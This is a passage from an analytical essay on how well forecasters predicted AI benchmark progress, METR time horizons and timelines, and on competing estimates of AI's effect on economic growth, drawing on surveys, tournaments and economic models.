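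Luck partly explains the size of the MATH error. The high score came from a single model, Minerva, whose developers published it on the day the question resolved. If they had published it a day later, the best score would still have been about 7 per cent and the forecast would have been slightly too high. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, told Steinhardt that without that limit he would have given more weight to high scores, but that 50.3 per cent would very likely still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, to forecast the MATH score for 2026 without that limit. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast.

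Looking at other new benchmarks could have led forecasters to widen their ranges. A reader of Steinhardt's post pointed out that the best score on Lambada rose from 7.3 to 49 per cent within a year of its introduction. Few people had yet tried to build a model for MATH, so its low starting score was weak evidence of how hard the benchmark was.

The surprise improved some forecasts for the following year. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* that the best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6 per cent, at the 41st percentile of his own July 2022 forecast. The MMLU result was at the 66th percentile of his forecast. The crowd on Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but missed MMLU badly for the second time. Their median MMLU forecast was 72.5 per cent, although Steinhardt had estimated that combining two existing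 methods would already give about 74.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for a tournament about threats to humanity. The table, drawn from FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probabilities they gave to four AI outcomes that later happened.

| Outcome | Experts (%) | Superforecasters (%) |
|---|---|---|
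| MATH score reached | 21.4 | 9.3 |
| MMLU score reached | 25.0 | 7.2 |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5 | 20.1 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6 | 2.3 |

The same advances in language models helped to produce all four outcomes. If the outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 500 on the experts' figures and 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters', which would make the experts look about 65 times better. If one surprise caused them all, the chance could have been as high as 8.6 per cent on the experts' figures and 2.3 per cent on the superforecasters', a ratio of less than four. The truth lies between these two cases, so the table is good evidence that both groups were too cautious, but much weaker evidence of how much better the experts did.

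Some of the superforecasters may have missed the news about Minerva. In the first round, at about the time Minerva passed 50 per cent on MATH, they gave only a 5 per cent chance that the best score would exceed 55 per cent in 2024. Steinhardt suggests they may have run out of time.

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed. So the participants did not generally underestimate new technology. On the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved, individual forecasters beat neither a rule that predicted no change nor one that extended the current trend. Even the median of their forecasts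 did not beat the trend rule.

### Better forecasts for 2025

In late 2024 and early 2025, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030, so they were far from typical. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the best scores at the end of 2025.

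| Benchmark | Score before the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80 per cent chance of containing the result. Depending on the benchmark, between 70 and 87 per cent of those ranges did contain it. This record is very different from the one in 2021, but the respondents were also different.

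Respondents seem to have overreacted to OpenAI's announcement of o3 in December 2024. OpenAI said the model had raised the best FrontierMath score from 2 per cent to about 25 per cent. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was about 30 per cent below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10 per cent above it afterwards. Epoch later tested o3 itself and got a score of about 19 per cent, so part of the gain OpenAI reported was noise.

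The one overestimate, on SWE-bench Verified, may reflect flaws in the benchmark more than the capabilities of AI, although Epoch AI doubted that flawed questions had held down scores. Epoch's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, which OpenAI published in February 2026. At least 59.4 per cent of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark, so a model without prior knowledge of those tests might have struggled to reach 88 per cent.

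Respondents did worse on questions about the wider world. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Only 58 per cent of their 80 per cent ranges contained that figure. The survey had given them an outdated starting point of $4.7 billion, when the correct figure was about $6.4 billion. But many assumed revenue would double or triple each year, which would have given at most about $19 billion even from the correct starting point. Respondents overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2 per cent when about 0.6 per cent did.

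### The expert panel

FRI now surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, industry staff and superforecasters. Its members disagree widely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in expert forecasts to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's uncertainty.

In November and December 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

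The case is less clear than it looks, because the benchmark's organisers keep changing the problems and this set had only 15. A reader of FRI's post noted that the four best models had each solved one problem before GPT-5.2 solved five. A model with a true success rate of 20 per cent would solve at least five of 15 about one time in six. The question counts the best score by any model, and if five such models had independent results, at least one would reach 33 per cent about three times in five. Even if later problem sets are harder, the question will still resolve at 33 per cent or more. The experts may therefore have underestimated how much luck could raise the best score, as well as how good the models would become.

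A second set of forecasts is more worrying for the panel. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for the tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. When it opened, the longest horizon at an 80 per cent success rate was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

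METR had tested that model in March, so much of the progress had already happened when the panel began to answer. But the panel's forecast also roughly followed METR's trend since 2019. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in 255 days implies a doubling time of about 216 days, or seven months. If the panel had assumed that horizons would keep doubling every 89 days, as they had since 2024, it would have forecast about 11 hours.

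For later years, the median expert expected progress to fall below even the slower trend, a doubling every seven months. Starting from 1.5 hours, that trend would reach an eight-hour horizon in about September 2027. The median expert thought this had a 50 per cent chance of happening by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Like the International Energy Agency in its solar projections, the experts assumed that fast growth was about to slow, though this time that may be right.

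Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who came third in the 2025 survey, made a similar error even though she allowed for faster recent growth. In January 2026 she forecast that the horizon at a 50 per cent success rate would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, a few hours more than the long-run trend, which pointed to a little under 20. In February METR put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, up from about five for the previous leader. Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that 24 hours was no longer very plausible, and guessed that the year-end figure would exceed 100 hours.

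### Forecasts that were too fast

AI 2027 is a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025. It depicts AI systems taking over AI research during 2027 and becoming superintelligent by the end of the year. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors had expected somewhat slower progress, but they included dated predictions so that readers could check the pace. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), they concluded that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace.

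At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, 6.5 months of its predicted progress took ten months. The start of 2027 is 21 months after April 2025, and the start of 2028 is 33 months after. Dividing both by 0.65 gives about 32 and 51 months, which moves the takeover of AI research from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. The authors expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in later years, so their adjusted dates are mid-2028 to mid-2030.

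The grade depends on how the predictions are combined. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, and these did better than the rest. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* averages each category first, so that computing power counts no more than other topics. Giving each prediction equal weight raises the pace to 75 per cent of the scenario's. Both methods are defensible, but the authors chose the one that made their scenario look worse. The median prediction was at 84 per cent, and at that pace the events the scenario places in 2027 would happen between about May 2027 and July 2028.

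A forecast that misses a benchmark score by a few points can be wrong by many months, because scores near the top of a benchmark rise slowly. AI 2027 predicted that coding agents would score 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) describes a score of 82 per cent at the end of September as remarkably close. But the accepted score for the end of the year in AI Digest's survey was only 80.9 per cent, so by that measure agents were at least six months behind the prediction.

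Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, and other forecasters pushed back their expected dates during 2025. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) reports that its author's probability of AI fully automating AI research by the start of 2029 fell from 25 to 15 per cent. By the end of 2025, forecasters who had expected rapid progress seemed to be moving steadily towards later dates. Progress in early 2026 then surprised Kokotajlo and Lifland. They had assumed that METR's horizon was doubling every 5.5 months, but in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) Kokotajlo cut this to four months and Lifland to 4.5. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened their timelines slightly again.

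The Metaculus forecast for "weakly general AI" also moved later between 2025 and 2026. The question is when a single system will pass a set of tests that includes a form of the Turing test and a video game. In July 2026, the median date on the site's list of questions on artificial general intelligence (AGI) was August 2028. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that forecasts of this type had earlier moved much further in the other direction, from about 50 years away to about five.

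A forecast date can move later even when progress is not disappointing. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 25 per cent chance of happening in any year. The median wait is then about 2.4 years, however long the forecaster has been waiting. Each year without the event moves the median date a year later, although the forecaster has learned nothing new about the chance. A later date is evidence of a slowdown only if it has moved by more than the forecaster's earlier beliefs implied.

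Cotra's other forecasts for 2026 help test whether forecasters always err in one direction. In each of five areas, she named one task that she gave AI about an 80 per cent chance of achieving by the end of the year and another that she gave about 20 per cent, which implies an expected total of five successes. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), AI systems had clearly achieved two of the ten by mid-August, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. No system had organised a wedding, but AI could probably make a simple game from a one-paragraph prompt, and its mathematics had arguably reached the standard of a top journal.

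She judged that progress was 30 to 50 per cent faster than she had predicted. It is hard to tell from the count alone whether she was right, because two to four successes by August is compatible with five by December. She had also chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI, and she used two AI models to help with the scoring.

### Has the trend changed?

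If progress sped up around 2024, forecasters who fitted one trend to all the data would have been too slow afterwards. Individual benchmarks are poor evidence of this because models soon reach the top of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combine results from 38 benchmarks into one scale:

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b determines how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-curve from 0 to 100 per cent. A model scores 50 per cent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models' scores link the tests they took.

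Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to the leading models and found growth of 0.55 units a year, about half the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Extending the line to October 2028 gave a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95 per cent range of 2.6 to 30 weeks that assumes growth stays linear.

Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version of this measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch fitted two lines to data up to December 2025 and found that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. The new rate was about 15 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 8. A plausible cause is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released its first one later in 2024. But choosing the date that gives the best fit tends to exaggerate the size of a break.

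Results from 2026 are a fairer test, because Epoch did not use them to find the break. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. At 8 points a year, the best score in September 2026 would have been about 158 or 159, and at 15 points a year, about 166. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167, according to Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend* puts growth since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. These results are good evidence that the faster rate lasted into 2026, but they do not suggest a further acceleration.

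METR's measurements show a similar change. The time horizon at a 50 per cent success rate has doubled about every seven months since 2019 (207 days on one estimate). For models released since 2024, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days. The table starts from a 12-hour horizon in February 2026 and extends each rate for two years. It also includes the rates that Kokotajlo and Lifland now use.

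| Doubling time | Doublings in two years | Horizon in February 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 3.5 | About 140 hours |
| 4.5 months | 5.3 | About 480 hours |
| 4 months | 6.0 | About 770 hours |
| 89 days | 8.2 | About 3,500 hours |

At 40 hours a week, 140 hours is three and a half weeks of work, and 3,500 hours is nearly two years. The forecasters who disagree about these figures have the same measurements, but they differ on whether data from 2019 to 2023 models is still evidence about the current rate.

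More data may not settle the question soon. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of about 3.6 doublings. That is two years of progress at the slower rate or less than 11 months at the faster one. METR's tests included only 19 software tasks that would take a human more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR put Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", and warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Unless METR finds longer tasks, neither Cotra's original forecast of 24 hours nor her later guess of more than 100 can be scored properly.

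### From test scores to dates

These exercises involved many forecasters but provide few independent tests of their forecasting, because the outcomes were related. The 2021 contest and the 2022 tournament both covered MATH and MMLU, and scores on both rose largely because language models improved. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks for 2025 also tend to rise together. Someone who expected fast general progress would have done well on most of these questions for the same reason.

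The choice of benchmarks also matters. Question writers tend to pick new benchmarks on which models still do badly, because they want scores that could change. When a score starts at 7 per cent, later results can far exceed a forecast but can hardly fall far short of it. SWE-bench Verified started at about 72 per cent in the 2025 survey, which left much less room for an underestimate, and it was the only benchmark in that survey on which forecasters overestimated progress. Scores on Steinhardt's image test, which measured robustness rather than general ability, also improved more slowly than forecast.

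Broader lists of predictions have a different weakness when they don't include probabilities. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Without a probability for each forecast, we can't tell whether a 48 per cent hit rate is good, because it would be poor for safe predictions but impressive for bold ones.

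Forecasters' accuracy on AI benchmarks has so far been little help in judging their predictions of when transformative AI will arrive. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as accurately as people who expected this later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference was well within chance (p = 0.39). In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on resolved questions had almost no correlation with forecasts of long-term risks. Five years of results may be too few to reveal a relationship.

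Forecasters who agree on every future benchmark score can still disagree about what the scores imply. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. They differ crucially in how much they think benchmark progress counts towards human-level AI. Benchmark tasks usually have clear instructions and quick feedback, while real research often has neither. Researchers still disagree about what tests of AI research ability imply for the economy, so the pilot survey described in METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) put this question to eight experts and ten superforecasters.

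Forecasts of transformative AI also rely on inputs that no benchmark question covers. Cotra's influential 2020 model estimated when developers could afford enough computing power to train such a system. A reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a later review of the model by the blogger Scott Alexander. He found that it had predicted spending and the price of computing well, but had assumed that algorithms would become 30 per cent more efficient each year, when the true figure was about 200 per cent. Over five years, efficiency would grow about 4-fold at the assumed rate and about 240-fold at the true one. Cotra had based the 30 per cent estimate mainly on a study of an older image-recognition task, on which researchers had already found the easy improvements.

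Forecast dates can differ by decades depending on how the event is defined. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. The same survey's median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. FRI's panel uses another definition, under which a commercial system must beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. The panel's median expert gives an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and expects it in 2050 if that happens.

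## Forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth

Forecasters who agree about when AI will match human workers can still disagree about what it will do to the economy. Published estimates of how much AI will add to yearly growth over the next decade or two range from less than a tenth of a percentage point to about 30 points. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts the gap between the extremes at nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035. Most economists' forecasts are near the low end, where growth would stay close to its past average. These economists may be anchoring on the past, or they may have good reasons to expect the same regime to continue.

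### From 0.07 points to 30

Tom Cunningham, an economist who used to work at OpenAI, compares 14 estimates in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025). They include estimates from Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the Penn Wharton Budget Model, the OECD, Goldman Sachs, the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, and Epoch AI's GATE model.

| Estimate | Extra growth a year (points) | Assumption about AI |
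|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 0.07 | It affects 4.6% of tasks within ten years |
| Penn Wharton, 2025 | 0.15 | Firms profitably automate 23% of exposed tasks |
| OECD, 2024 | 0.25–0.6 | It saves about 30% of the cost of a task |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | 1.5 | It could do up to a quarter of current work |
| Korinek and Suh, 2024 | 18 | It can do every task within 20 years |
| Epoch AI (GATE), 2025 | 30 | It can do most tasks within two decades |

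The figures are not strictly comparable because some refer to output, some to output per worker, and some to total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital.

The largest forecasts are also conditional. Korinek and Suh assumed full automation and worked out what would follow. GATE's 30 per cent comes from the model's default settings, and Cunningham quotes its lead author, Ege Erdil, as saying that he did not personally expect growth like that in the United States over the next ten years. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, the model's makers also called its figure of 23 per cent growth for 2027 extremely unlikely.

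Cunningham concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". He thought Acemoglu and Korinek would give similar forecasts if they made the same assumptions about AI. A survey published a few months later tested this by asking many people about the same AI.

### What economists expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents about eight hours on average. It described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030.

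In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all five-day jobs, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks, does years of research in months or days, and controls robots that can work in any home or factory. A capability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a human. Respondents gave each scenario a probability, then forecast US growth overall and under each scenario.

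| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid AI | Growth 2025–29 | Growth 2025–29 if rapid | Growth 2045–49 | Growth 2045–49 if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 62% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 59% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Economists gave the rapid scenario an average probability of 14 per cent. If that scenario occurred, they expected 55 per cent of adults to be working or looking for work by 2050, compared with about 62 per cent now. Their median growth forecast for the scenario, 3.5 per cent, is still below the 4.1 per cent that the United States averaged from 1951 to 1973, although the population was growing faster then.

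Only about 3 per cent of the experts Karger and colleagues invited completed the survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, calls the respondents "leading economists", but only two came from the study's list of well-known economists, and 37 per cent had published in one of the top five journals. The respondents were also younger and more often European than the invited economists as a whole. Weighting the answers to correct for experience and location slightly lowered the growth forecasts.

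Economists most often explained their forecasts by saying that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers each took decades to raise measured productivity. They also mentioned the historical record of growth, an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of power, chips and data centres. Some thought that rapid AI progress could reduce growth by causing unrest or driving people out of work.

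The economists' forecast of 2.5 per cent growth is less conservative than it looks. Eight of nine other forecasts for 2025 to 2029, mostly from official bodies and banks, were between 1.9 and 2.1 per cent. For 2045 to 2049, the only two other forecasts available were 1.3 and 1.6 per cent. The economists therefore predicted about a percentage point more long-run growth than official forecasters did. Their forecasts for total factor productivity imply that its growth will accelerate by 2050 about as much as it did during the computer boom of the late 1990s.

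The economists' overall forecast is also consistent with their forecasts for each scenario. Their median forecasts for 2025 to 2029 were 2.0 per cent growth with slow AI progress, 2.6 with moderate progress and 3.3 with rapid progress. Weighting these by the average probabilities gives 0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5 per cent. If the economists had given rapid progress a 50 per cent chance, the result would have been only about 2.8 per cent. Their overall forecast is low mainly because they expect little extra growth even from very capable AI.

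### Is the disagreement about AI or economics?

Karger and colleagues disagree with Cunningham. They split the variation in economists' forecasts with the law of total variance, where g is growth and S is the scenario:

Var(g) = E[Var(g | S)] + Var(E[g | S])

The first term is variation in growth within scenarios, and the second is variation in expected growth between them. Each can be divided further into the uncertainty each forecaster expressed and the disagreement between forecasters.

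| Share of variance in economists' growth forecasts | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Own uncertainty about the scenario | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement about the scenario | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the variation in the growth forecasts comes from individual economists being very unsure, not from disagreement between them. Disagreement about AI's economic effects accounts for about 50 times as much of the variation as disagreement about the pace of AI progress.

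The scenarios may hide some disagreement about AI. The rapid scenario has no upper limit, so two economists who both imagined it could have had different levels of AI capability in mind. Karger and colleagues accept this but think the effect is small, because respondents' written reasons suggest that they understood the scenarios in broadly similar ways. Because the calculation combines the slow and moderate scenarios, it also counts disagreement over which of them is likelier as disagreement about economics. Growth forecasts under the two scenarios differ by only 0.6 points, so this can't change the result much.

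More importantly, the result depends on how little growth the economists expected from rapid AI. A quarter of them gave that scenario a probability of 6.7 per cent or less, and a quarter gave it 20 per cent or more. If rapid AI adds one percentage point to growth, the 13.3-point gap between those probabilities changes expected growth by only 0.13 points. If it added 13 points, the same gap would change expected growth by 1.7 points, and disagreement about the pace of AI would matter a great deal.

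Cunningham and Karger can both be partly right. The highest published estimates are based on much more capable AI than Acemoglu assumes. But when economists were told to assume such AI, their median growth forecast was 3.5 per cent, while Korinek and Suh's model gives 18 per cent, and that gap comes mainly from differences over economics rather than over AI's capabilities.

### The 15 per cent question

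In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, participants estimated the probability that world output would grow by more than 15 per cent in any year before 2100. The superforecasters' median estimate fell from 5 to 2.5 per cent after months of discussion, while the AI experts' median stayed at 25 per cent.

The institute later organised an adversarial collaboration, in which 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks trying to find out why they disagreed. Their main question was the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, not economic growth. Neither group changed its forecast much after considering the other's arguments. The worried group's median probability fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent.

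*Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?*, an August 2026 essay in the magazine Asterisk, attributes much of the wider dispute to starting beliefs. The tournament figures illustrate how this could work. Superforecasters started at 2.5 per cent (odds of about 1 to 39) and AI experts at 25 per cent (odds of 1 to 3). Suppose both groups see evidence that is five times as likely if growth of 15 per cent is coming as if it isn't. Each group should multiply its odds by five, which moves superforecasters to 11 per cent and AI experts to 63 per cent. Both would have updated correctly, but they would be further apart in percentage points than before.

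Superforecasters and AI experts may start from different reference classes. Economic growth has sped up dramatically perhaps twice in the last 10,000 years, after the invention of farming and during the Industrial Revolution. That implies a chance of about 2 per cent a century, close to the superforecasters' answer. An AI expert might instead start from the chance of building machines that can replace human workers, then ask how such machines would affect growth. We can't tell from history which starting point is better, because nobody has built such machines before.

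### Reasons to expect growth near its past rate

Output per person in the most advanced economies has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1900, according to Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*. Electricity, cars, antibiotics and computers all arrived in that time, and none lifted growth far above 2 per cent for long. The economist Nicholas Bloom made a similar argument in Clark Center's *AI and Productivity Growth*, a poll of prominent economists. Steady 2 per cent growth may even have depended on a supply of large inventions, in which case AI would be the next one needed to sustain it.

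Acemoglu's estimate starts from individual tasks. It relies on a result called Hulten's theorem, which says that a small cost saving in one part of the economy raises total productivity by the saving multiplied by that part's share of the economy. He took an estimate that AI could affect about 20 per cent of US work tasks and another that firms would find it profitable to automate 23 per cent of those within ten years. He assumed savings of 27 per cent of labour costs on each, and labour makes up a little under three-fifths of total costs:

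0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.7 per cent over ten years

Daron Acemoglu's "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity by about 0.7 per cent over ten years, or 0.07 per cent a year. It then lowers the ten-year total to about 0.5 per cent, because early studies had measured easy tasks, where AI's gains are likely to be larger.

The multiplication is hard to dispute, but its inputs reflect AI at one moment. The 23 per cent comes from a study of computer vision, and the 20 per cent from judgements that researchers made in 2023. The method also leaves out new products and faster research. In the Clark Center's *AI and Growth*, Acemoglu wrote of "huge uncertainty" and said that applications able to raise growth substantially did not exist yet.

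A stronger argument, which also applies to very capable AI, is that tasks depend on one another. If a job has ten steps that take an hour each and AI makes five of them instant, the job still takes five hours. Output per worker doubles, however good the AI is at its five steps. More generally, suppose AI makes a share β of tasks free and workers move to the rest. Output per worker is then multiplied by

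(1 − β)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. In the ten-step job, σ is zero. The table also shows a σ of 0.5, a value that economists often assume.

| Share of tasks automated | Output per worker if σ = 0 | Output per worker if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |

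If automating half of all tasks took 20 years, output per worker would grow by 3.5 per cent a year if the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) were zero, and by about 7 per cent if it were 0.5. Growth would then stop unless automation continued. The largest gains come from automating the last tasks, so growth would stay at its old rate only if important tasks remained out of AI's reach or took a long time to automate.

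The growth economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti built a model with such bottlenecks, or "weak links". Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports that AI raises output in their model by only 4 per cent by 2040, and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Coey objects that they set the model's parameters using more than 40 years of past data. Those data can show how much bottlenecks mattered when machines took over a few tasks at a time, but they include no period in which one technology became capable of most tasks.

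According to OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas argued in a September 2026 essay that AI is extremely unlikely to produce double-digit growth over the next 10 to 15 years. But their baseline is growth of 4 to 5 per cent, which is above the past trend and higher than the median economist in Karger's survey expected even with rapid AI.

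### Reasons to expect a large acceleration

The steady 2 per cent growth rate applies to only one period. *Eureka all day long* (2025), a press article, gives average world growth of 0.1 per cent a year in the 17 centuries before 1700, 0.5 per cent from 1700 to 1820, 1.9 per cent by the end of the 19th century and 2.8 per cent in the 20th. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection*, a debate about explosive growth, the researcher Tamay Besiroglu argued that a tenfold acceleration is therefore "something of a historical norm". He added that countries catching up with richer ones have often grown by more than 10 per cent a year.

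How much this supports a forecast of 30 per cent growth depends, as with solar power, on what the forecaster expects to repeat. Another tenfold rise would take growth from 3 per cent to 30, while another rise of about 3 points would take it to 6. The rise in points is also better measured. If growth before 1700 was 0.03 per cent instead of 0.1, it later rose about 90-fold instead of 30-fold, but still by about 3 points. Countries that grew by 10 per cent a year show that an economy can build factories and cities that fast, but they were mostly adopting technology that already existed elsewhere.

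Forecasters have extrapolated accelerating growth before and been wrong. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to world population. On their curve, growth sped up as the population rose, and the population reached infinity on 13 November 2026. The actual growth rate peaked within a decade and has fallen since. Harford (2025) points out in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* that the US economy also looked ready for a surge in the late 1960s, but growth then slumped.

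For most of history, more people produced more ideas, ideas raised output, and higher output allowed the population to grow. Growth may have stopped accelerating because richer families began to have fewer children, which broke this loop. This explanation is central to the case that AI could make growth accelerate again. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue that AI workers could restore the loop, because a company can build more of them whenever it has money to invest.

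The standard production function shows why this matters:

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

With technology held fixed, doubling capital and labour doubles output. Investment can't double the number of human workers, but it could double the supply of labour if AI can replace them. Some of the new AI workers would also do research, which improves technology, so doubling capital and labour would more than double output. If each doubling multiplied output by 2.2 and the economy invested a fixed share of output, the growth rate of capital and AI labour would rise by a tenth with every doubling.

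Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections, including regulation, bottlenecks in production and problems with controlling AI. They found none of them decisive, and estimated that if AI can broadly replace human labour, the chance of explosive growth by 2100 is about half. Their argument depends largely on that condition, because if AI could replace people at only 90 per cent of tasks, human labour would limit output again.

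### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed recent case for a fast acceleration. It describes three paths for the US economy to the start of 2030, without assigning them probabilities. The table shows their main assumptions. A log gain of 0.30 means that AI makes workers or machines 35 per cent more productive at a task, and a log gain of 0.80 more than doubles their productivity.

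| Scenario | Share of tasks AI can affect | Share of those where people use it | Gain per task (log) | TFP above the path without AI | GDP growth in the year to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.7% | 2.4% |
| Substantial | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 3.1% | 5.4% |
| Extreme | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 13.4% | 15.4% |

Acemoglu's simple multiplication comes close to the model's figures for TFP. Multiplying the first three numbers in each row by labour's 60 per cent share of income gives 0.7, 3.2 and 14.4 per cent. That supports Cunningham, since similar accounting produces both very small and very large effects. But AI's abilities account for only part of the 20-fold difference between the modest and extreme products, because how quickly people start using a technology depends on the economy. Between those two cases, the share of tasks AI can affect grows by a factor of 2.5,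 the share where people use it by a factor of three, and the gain per task by a factor of about 2.7.

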